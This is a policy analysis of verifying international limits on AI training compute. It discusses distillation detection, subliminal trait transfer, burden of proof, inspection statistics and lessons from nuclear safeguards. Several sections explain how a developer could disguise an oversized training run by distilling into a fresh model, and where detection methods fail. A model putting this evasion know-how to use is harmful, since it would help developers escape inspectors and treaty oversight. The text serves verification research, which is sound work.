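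A developer who wanted to pass off the original weights as the result of a shorter run would need a false transcript, and nobody knows what that would cost. Even if it cost twice as much as the original run, the amount Shavit allows for, the total would be about $16 million. That would lower the company's limit only to 17% and barely change the state's.

### Ability that doesn't fit the declaration

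A replacement that performs too well for its declared compute might arouse suspicion, but a replacement keeps less ability the better it hides its history. If the student closed a fifth of the gap in loss, as Lu and Liu's student did on familiar text, inverting the Chinchilla law would give about 1.5 trillion training tokens instead of the declared 1 trillion. Switching between two published sets of constants for the law can change the estimate by more than that.

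If the student matched its teacher completely, the same calculation would give 15 trillion tokens. The developer could still attribute a 15-fold discrepancy to better methods, since Ho's best guess is that progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 each year. The Verifier could then ask the developer to train a small model with the claimed methods while inspectors watched. If the small model wasn't unusually efficient, the explanation would be much less believable, though some methods may help only at larger scales.

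### Identifying the teacher

Student models also pick up habits from their teachers. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, each on text from one of five larger models, then tried to identify each copy's teacher. Measuring how similar the student's text was to each candidate's was almost useless. Grammatical patterns worked better. A simple classifier that used common sequences of four part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on) identified the right teacher about 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

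Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier model from the same family. For each candidate teacher, the score is

score = (earlier model's loss on the teacher's answers) − (student's loss on the same answers)

Suppose the earlier model has a loss of 1.20 on teacher A's answers and 1.00 on teacher B's, while the student has losses of 0.90 and 0.85. A is the more likely teacher, because the student improved by 0.30 on A's answers and only 0.15 on B's. Comparing only the student's losses would point to B, because B's answers were already easier for the earlier model to predict.

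The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues had trained themselves. In one set of tests, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its written reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. This limits the method because many companies don't publish their models' full reasoning.

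It was harder to tell whether any of the candidates had been the teacher. Rawat and colleagues were right in 63 of 76 cases when they set the detection threshold using other students of the same teachers, but in only 46 when they had to set it using different teachers. Random guessing would be right in about 38. When the real teacher was missing from the list, they named a wrong one for 5 of the 19 students.

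A treaty inspector may face all these difficulties together. The replacement in the example started from random numbers, so there is no earlier model to compare it with, and a developer hiding a large run wouldn't put the secret teacher on a list of candidates. Rawat and colleagues tested students that learned from a single teacher in the last stage of training, and left students with several teachers or stages for later work. Their method is better suited to catching a company that copied a rival's published model.

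Other methods also need a known teacher. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) requires only the student's weights and the ability to query each candidate teacher. It generates its own test inputs, so it doesn't need the training data, but the paper tests it only on image classifiers and image generators. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces individual steps in a student's reasoning to its teacher by comparing the probabilities that the teacher, the student and the student's original version assign to each step, so an inspector would need all three models.

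An inspector also has to know how much two models would resemble each other without teaching. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a Llama model learned from the written reasoning of a model in another family. On mathematics problems, a measure of their agreement about which sentences were important rose from 0.70 before training to 0.78 after. The increase is evidence of teaching, but an inspector who saw only the 0.78 might attribute the agreement to teaching when most of it was already there.

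Rawat and colleagues found a more distinctive pattern in OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which use unusual typographic characters more often than other models do. Four models trained on o1's outputs picked up the pattern. They scored between 0.057 and 0.073 on a measure of it, while nine models that probably hadn't been trained on o1's outputs scored at most 0.037. Rawat and colleagues also note that later training can often weaken or remove watermarks, which are signals that a provider adds to its model's outputs. The same is true of fingerprints like this one, so inspectors shouldn't rely on one to survive a determined attempt to remove it.

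### Subliminal learning

Some inherited traits don't appear in the training text, such as the animal preferences that Tang and colleagues' student models picked up from lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025, using a teacher model instructed to love owls, and called it subliminal learning. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student had the same starting weights.

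*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's intermediate values in a particular direction, and training on the numbers teaches the student a similar shift. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, so training on the numbers should do little to give an unrelated student the trait. When Blank and colleagues shifted an OLMo model towards a trait, it became worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait.

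Experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that this kind of trace often weakens but doesn't disappear when a replacement starts from new random weights. This explanation alone would predict that it disappears. The share of students that beat every control was 97% when the models had the same base model, 47% when they shared only their starting weights, and 19% when their starting weights and data order both differed.

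New starting weights made less difference when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, as the replacement in the example does. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs from the same base model, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Part of the reason is that the teacher's probabilities include those for the animals' names. When the researchers removed the names from the calculation in a related test, much less of the preference passed to the student. Most of the detailed experiments used models with 160 million parameters, so the effect could be stronger or weaker in large models.

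*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to read an acquired trait from the changes that fine-tuning made to a student's weights, without the teacher's data. The method requires the student's base model, and the replacement's equivalent is its random initial weights, which the developer may have deleted.

### Chips, power and people

Training a replacement doesn't remove the evidence that the original run left outside the weights. At the speed assumed earlier, a thousand chips would need 108 days for the original run but only seven for the declared run. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the original run consumed about 3.9 gigawatt-hours and the declared run 0.26. The staff who worked on the original run might also disclose it.

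This is stronger evidence of a hidden run than anything in the replacement's weights, but it shows only that chips were busy. A developer could say that they were serving customers or running small experiments. A thousand chips would draw only 1.5 megawatts, which is easy to overlook in a data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts. Physical evidence is more useful for larger runs, and for a Verifier who already tracks what the chips do.

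### Which side has the advantage?

An inspector has the better chance if the teacher is a known model, its written reasoning is available, and the inspector has the earlier model from which the student was trained. If the teacher is secret and the student started from random weights, a developer willing to accept a weaker model probably has the advantage over an inspector who sees only the final weights. Nobody has tested this with a developer trying to hide the training history and an inspector trying to uncover it.

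An experiment could measure how much of a model's ability a disguised replacement keeps for a given amount of extra compute. A laboratory could train an 8-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens, then use it to teach students of the same size on 100 billion, 300 billion and 700 billion tokens. Each student would need a control model of the same size, trained on the same text without the teacher. All of this would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Nemotron-3 8B. If the student taught on 100 billion tokens came close to its teacher, disguise would take little extra compute. The loss of ability would be a real deterrent to anyone who had to use the replacement if even the student taught on 700 billion tokens fell well short.

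The same models could then be used to test detection blind. Outside testers would receive the students and their twins without the teacher and try to tell which were which. They would repeat the test with a list of candidate teachers that included the real one, and again with a list that didn't. A separate team would learn how the tests worked and, within a fixed compute budget, prepare new students designed to pass them. The testers would then try once more with new methods, as a Verifier who had kept the files could.

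False accusations should count as heavily as missed disguises. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 declared models have a hidden teacher, and a test detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest models. It would flag 16 disguised models and 49 honest ones, so about three out of four accusations would be wrong. Inspectors could use a test with that error rate to decide which developers to ask for records, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty.

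## Who must prove what under an AI agreement

Sometimes an inspector and a developer will disagree about a model's training history, and the weights will be consistent with both accounts. The outcome then depends on who has to prove their case. Negotiators could agree to treat a model as legal unless forensic tests show a breach, or as illegal unless the developer has a valid record made during training.

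### Whom each default harms by mistake

If an agreement presumes compliance, most mistakes will favour violators. The inspector has to prove the breach, but weights give at best a lower bound on training compute. If that bound is 10^22 FLOP and the limit is 10^25, the developer is cleared however much compute it used. The developer also has a reason to delete its checkpoints, since they could help the inspector. These mistakes harm rivals who kept to the limit and anyone the limit was meant to protect.

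A record requirement harms honest developers with poor records. A storage system might fail, or a supplier of training data might never have logged which model wrote the data. Chips also make occasional silent errors, so rerunning the training may not reproduce part of an honest record. A developer in that position can't use the weights to prove compliance, since the weights put no upper limit on how much training was done. The requirement is therefore fair only if developers knew about it before they started training.

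Still, an honest developer can reduce this risk by keeping backups and paying for better logging, whereas it has no control over whether a forensic test misreads its model. It also holds most of the evidence, which is a common reason for placing the burden of proof on a party.

One compromise is to treat a missing training record as a separate offence. Mauricio Baker and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. The agreement could also presume that a party that refuses is hiding a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A lost record is less suspicious than a refusal, but a regulator could still fine the developer for losing it without finding that the training run was too large.

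### What the law presumes today

The EU AI Act's presumption about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP concerns systemic risk. Under Article 52, as adopted in 2024, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Notification can be due before training ends, because developers plan the computation for a large run in advance. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument and can also designate models as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

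The provider therefore has to rebut the presumption that compute above the threshold implies risk, but the law doesn't presume how much compute the provider used. A provider that calculates 9 × 10^24 FLOP has no threshold crossing to report, and a missing training record doesn't put its model over the threshold. The Commission can still request documents and evaluate the model. If the provider refuses or supplies false information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

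California's SB 53 comes closer to presuming compliance. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours.

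SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the state when a run passes 10^26 operations. If California's attorney general suspected a company of understating its compute to escape the law, the state would have to prove it in court. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

### What a failed test can justify

Take the same error rates as in the hidden-teacher example, where the test caught 80% of violators and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, but suppose that 10% of developers violate the rule. Out of 1,000 developers, 100 are violators, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 who complied. The probability that a flagged developer is guilty is therefore

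80 / (80 + 45) = 64%

The answer depends heavily on how common violations are:

| Share of developers who violate | Chance that a flagged developer is guilty | Chance that an unflagged developer is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 87% | 8.3% |

As more people comply with a rule, a positive result from the same test is less likely to mean guilt, because there are fewer violators. Inspectors also won't know the true share of violators, so they should be wary of quoting any one of these figures as the probability of guilt.

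Whether 64% is high enough depends on what happens next. Let B be the benefit of penalising a real violator and H the harm of penalising an innocent developer. A penalty does more good than harm on average only if the probability of guilt, p, satisfies

p > H / (B + H)

If wrongly penalising someone does nine times as much harm as rightly penalising someone does good, a penalty is justified only when the probability of a violation is above 90%. A result of 64% is well below that. The only harm in inspecting someone who complied is the cost and disruption of the visit. If that harm is a quarter of the benefit of inspecting a violator, an inspection is worthwhile when the probability is above 20%.

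If inspectors visited all 125 flagged developers, 64% of their inspections would reach a violator (80 of 125), compared with 10% if they chose developers at random. The other 20 violators would be among the 875 developers who passed, so inspectors should visit some of those too.

Inspectors also need fairly strong evidence before a penalty makes sense. To raise the probability of a violation from 64% to 95%, they would need to find something about 11 times as likely under a violation as under compliance. A training segment that repeatedly fails to reproduce on working hardware might be enough. A second test on the same weights would probably share some of the first test's errors.

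In the first years of an agreement, a missing training record would be a good reason to investigate but a poor reason to conclude that a run was illegal. Suppose there are 900 compliant developers and 100 violators, 10% of the compliant developers can't produce a complete record, and 10% of the violators fake one. Then 90 compliant developers and 90 violators fail the requirement, so a developer who fails has a 50% chance of being a violator. If better record-keeping cuts the failure rate among compliant developers to 1%, that chance rises to 91%.

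When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or staff more closely. If doubts remained, it could ask to see more of the developer's information, including its code. In extreme cases, it could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a developer can't gain by committing many small violations that each look ambiguous. Partial penalties seem sensible for repeated anomalies, but if a developer were penalised after a single flag from the test above, there would still be a 36% chance that it was innocent.

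### Correct declarations and complete ones

Most proposals for AI agreements start with declarations, in which each party states what chips, runs or models it has. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a developer trains four large models and accurately declares three, its declaration is correct but incomplete. Inspectors could repeat every step of the three declared runs without finding an error or learning anything about the fourth.

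Baker and colleagues took this distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' declarations of nuclear material. In their scheme, organisations declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The declarations of use include model weights, data, code and the intermediate results that inspectors need. The checks would run on protected hardware, such as a trusted cluster, to keep this material secret.

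The Verifier then has four tasks:

- Check that the declared work really took place as described.
- Check that it followed the rules.
- Check that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- Check that there are no undeclared clusters.

A violator will choose the route that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch a false training record 95% of the time and secret work on a declared cluster 90% of the time, but a hidden cluster only 30% of the time. The violator would then build a hidden cluster and face about a 30% chance of detection, which better training records would not change. A violator might also split the work between a declared cluster and a hidden one, so that neither part looks large. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by checking each cluster for work at half the size the rule permits.

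The rule determines how many of these tasks are necessary. If a company promises to serve customers with a particular model, inspectors only have to check that it does. But a claim to have trained nothing above 10^25 FLOP covers everything the company trained, so inspectors have to look for training runs the company didn't report.

In the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which invites corrections, Naci Cankaya of MIRI proposes a stricter way to handle declarations. In this design, network taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. The developer keeps the original data and writes a manifest of what the servers were doing at each time. The inspectors treat the manifest as an unproven claim. They pick some of the hashes at random, and computers trusted by each side check the original data and repeat the calculation.

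If the developer can't produce the data behind a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data matches the hash but the repeated calculation gives a different answer, an investigation must follow, because the cause could be a false manifest or a technical fault. If the two sides' computers give different results, no result leaves the site and an investigation follows.

This makes the developer responsible for keeping evidence, but not for every unexplained error. To tell faults from cheating, the two sides would need to test beforehand how often the system goes wrong, and agree on an investigation that attributes each mismatch to error or malice. Cankaya leaves the design of that investigation open.

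### Runs that nobody declared

Inspectors can count chips and hours to find undeclared runs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe a data centre that keeps a registry of what its chips do. Inspectors check the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

To rule out an undeclared training run, inspectors would have to account for almost all of a data centre's chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. At the chip speed and 30% utilisation in the earlier examples, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 4.1 million chip-hours, or 4.7% of that. Inspectors would have to account for more than 95% of the hours to rule out a run of that size, and more than 99.5% to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP.

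An operator could also hide spare time inside a declared run by understating its utilisation. If the run reached 40% utilisation but the operator claims 30%, a quarter of the declared time was free for other work. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an unsolved problem.

The registry covers only chips that inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more promising than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Small sites matter too, because developers are getting better at spreading one run over several places. A few sites with 5,000 chips each might together complete a run that none could complete alone.

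Forensic tests on weights could help inspectors, because even a lower bound on training compute can be evidence against a developer who declared nothing. An ancestry test might show whether an undeclared model descends from a declared one, which would account for some of the computation. Either test could give inspectors a reason to ask questions without reconstructing the whole training history.

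Nuclear inspectors already use traces this way. According to a report by the IAEA (2025), inspectors visited three undeclared sites in Iran in 2019 and 2020, found uranium particles produced by human activity at each, and asked Iran to explain them. They didn't take samples at a fourth site because extensive cleaning and levelling had left nothing worth checking. The particles were good evidence that Iran's declarations were incomplete, but inspectors couldn't tell from them where the material had gone.

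### Models older than the agreement

A record requirement can't sensibly apply to a model that a developer trained before the agreement. The developer may have deleted the checkpoints and reused the chips, and it had no reason to lodge a commitment with anyone. For such a model, inspectors have to rely on the finished weights, staff memories, and whatever business records survive.

If an agreement exempted old models altogether, a developer could train a new model and claim that it was older than the agreement. To prevent this, the agreement could set a deadline for submitting a hash of every existing model. Any model whose hash was not submitted by the deadline would count as new and need a training record. The hash would prove that the file existed by then, but not how the developer had made it.

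The deadline would also encourage developers to train as much as possible beforehand. An old model could serve for years as a teacher or starting point for new ones, so its undocumented compute would matter to any rule that counts cumulative compute. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with states that made weapons material before accepting inspections.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to a review by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2022). It joined in July 1991 and accepted full IAEA inspections that September. In an interview published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, inspector Demetrius Perricos recalled that South Africa had melted the bombs' uranium into ingots and put them in a safe. It then presented several hundred kilograms as part of its opening inventory.

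Inspectors could weigh the ingots to check that the declaration was correct, but to check that it was complete, they had to work out how much uranium the country's enrichment plants had ever produced. The IAEA reported in September 1992 that its team had calculated balances of uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium usable in weapons, and audited the plants' records.

The method works because enrichment separates uranium-235 without creating or destroying it. A plant might turn 1,005 kilograms of natural uranium into 5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and 1,000 kilograms of leftovers, called tails. The natural uranium contains about 7.15 kilograms of uranium-235. The product contains 4.65 kilograms, so the tails should contain the other 2.5, or 0.25% of their weight. If old records wrongly give the tails' uranium-235 content as 0.20%, then 0.5 kilograms seems to be missing. That is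 about a tenth of the amount in the product, even though nobody has stolen or hidden any.

Something like this happened in South Africa. *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) reports that the first balances for both enrichment plants suggested missing uranium-235. This wasn't surprising, because the operators had kept poor accounts of the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. In March 1993, President de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme, and the IAEA added weapons experts to its team. The inspectors examined many thousands of operating records. In September 1993, the IAEA judged it reasonable to conclude that the balance at the pilot plant, which had made the weapons-grade uranium, was consistent with the natural uranium supplied to it. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, the IAEA was still checking whether the declaration of low-enriched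 uranium was complete.

South Africa's case is an encouraging example of judging an old programme fairly. Inspectors investigated a discrepancy further and accepted a reasonable explanation without demanding perfect records. But South Africa had given up its weapons and opened its sites and records. Perricos also said that experience in Iraq and North Korea had convinced inspectors that they needed to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct.

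### Reading a reactor's history

Records are less useful if the state that kept them has reason to lie. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, argued that people who knew a plant well could invent a false but internally consistent operating history. He proposed checking declarations against physical evidence in the plant.

Nuclear reactors make plutonium when uranium absorbs neutrons. Some neutrons also hit the permanent parts of the reactor, such as the graphite blocks around the fuel, and turn traces of other elements into long-lived radioactive isotopes. The amount of these isotopes grows with the total number of neutrons, so inspectors can use samples from several dozen points to estimate how much plutonium the reactor made. Fetter expected an accuracy of about 10%.

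Later work did much better. Wood, Reid and colleagues (2014), in *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology*, report standard errors below 2% for graphite reactors with well-known designs, after a full-scale demonstration at a British power station in the 1990s. For Russia's weapons plutonium, they calculated that the method would have an error of about 3% per reactor, allowing for losses when the plutonium was separated from the fuel. If the errors were independent, the total of 145 tonnes would be uncertain by about 1.5 tonnes, or 1%, compared with 8 tonnes for the best estimate from documents.

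Even an error of 1% leaves room for many weapons. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms per weapon for planning, so 1.5 tonnes is enough for about 180.

The physical evidence can also fit more than one history. The same neutrons can make plutonium or tritium, another weapons material, so Fetter's method can only check whether the declared amounts of both add up. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013), a study of ways to monitor reactors, explains that graphite gives total plutonium production directly, while measurements of spent fuel can fit more than one fuel history unless inspectors have more information.

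There is still no established forensic method for reconstructing past production of highly enriched uranium. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) puts the uncertainty at 120 tonnes either way, equivalent to about 5,000 weapons. Fetter had suggested examining isotopes in the enrichment tails. But if a plant made several products at once, different production histories could leave the same tails. Its owner could also hide some of the tails, though concealing a tenth of US production would mean hiding 100,000 tonnes of them.

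Honest records have gaps as well. Wood and colleagues report that the United States' books differ from its actual stock by 2.4 tonnes of plutonium and 3.2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Britain's differ by 0.29 and 0.22 tonnes, which its government attributed to missing or unclear records and inaccurate early measurements. If inspectors presumed guilt wherever old records were incomplete, the countries that had published the most detailed accounts would fail.

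### Iraq's burden to account for its past

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and give them up. Iraq destroyed many weapons that summer without inspectors present, and later couldn't document what it had destroyed. It had also lied in several declarations, so inspectors had good reason to doubt the rest.

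In January 2003, the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council about an Iraqi air force document indicating that Iraq had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Those 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix said that without evidence to the contrary, inspectors had to assume these quantities were unaccounted for, but he did not say that they existed. The United States and its allies invaded two months later, and the Iraq Survey Group, which they set up to search the country, found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

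Cankaya uses the mistaken intelligence on Iraq as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence. The case also shows why records matter. Iraq had the burden of proof, but by destroying weapons in secret it had lost the means to prove its account, even where that account was true. A developer that deletes an illegal model before inspectors arrive would have the same problem. Even if inspectors watched the deletion, they couldn't tell from it whether other copies existed, whereas inspectors who watch a bomb being cut up know that the bomb is gone.

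### Where the comparison fails

The nuclear methods depend on conservation of material. Uranium-235 that enters a plant has to come out somewhere, so comparing the amounts going in and out can reveal that some is missing. A developer can copy a model without using anything up, and the computation it did for an abandoned run leaves no material to weigh.

Neutrons also leave traces in a reactor's heavy graphite blocks, which the owner can't easily replace, and further operation only adds to those traces. By contrast, further training can alter every weight in a model, and a chip's working memory keeps no record of a job it ran last year. The physics of neutron absorption is also public and fixed, whereas the compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling.

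Using evidence from the plant as well as the product does carry over to AI. A developer's hardware can sometimes set an upper limit on an old model's training compute, which the model's weights can't do. Suppose purchase and rental records show that a developer had only 2,000 chips for the 200 days before it finished its first model. That is 9.6 million chip-hours, so even if every chip ran at its peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, the chips could have performed at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

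An agreement could use that maximum as the default figure for an old model and let the developer argue for a lower one with whatever records it has. The developer would then have a reason to produce honest records, and losing them would raise the figure but would not count as a finding of guilt. However, the maximum is valid only if inspectors know about every chip the developer used, and it doesn't include computation that other companies used for teacher models or starting weights.
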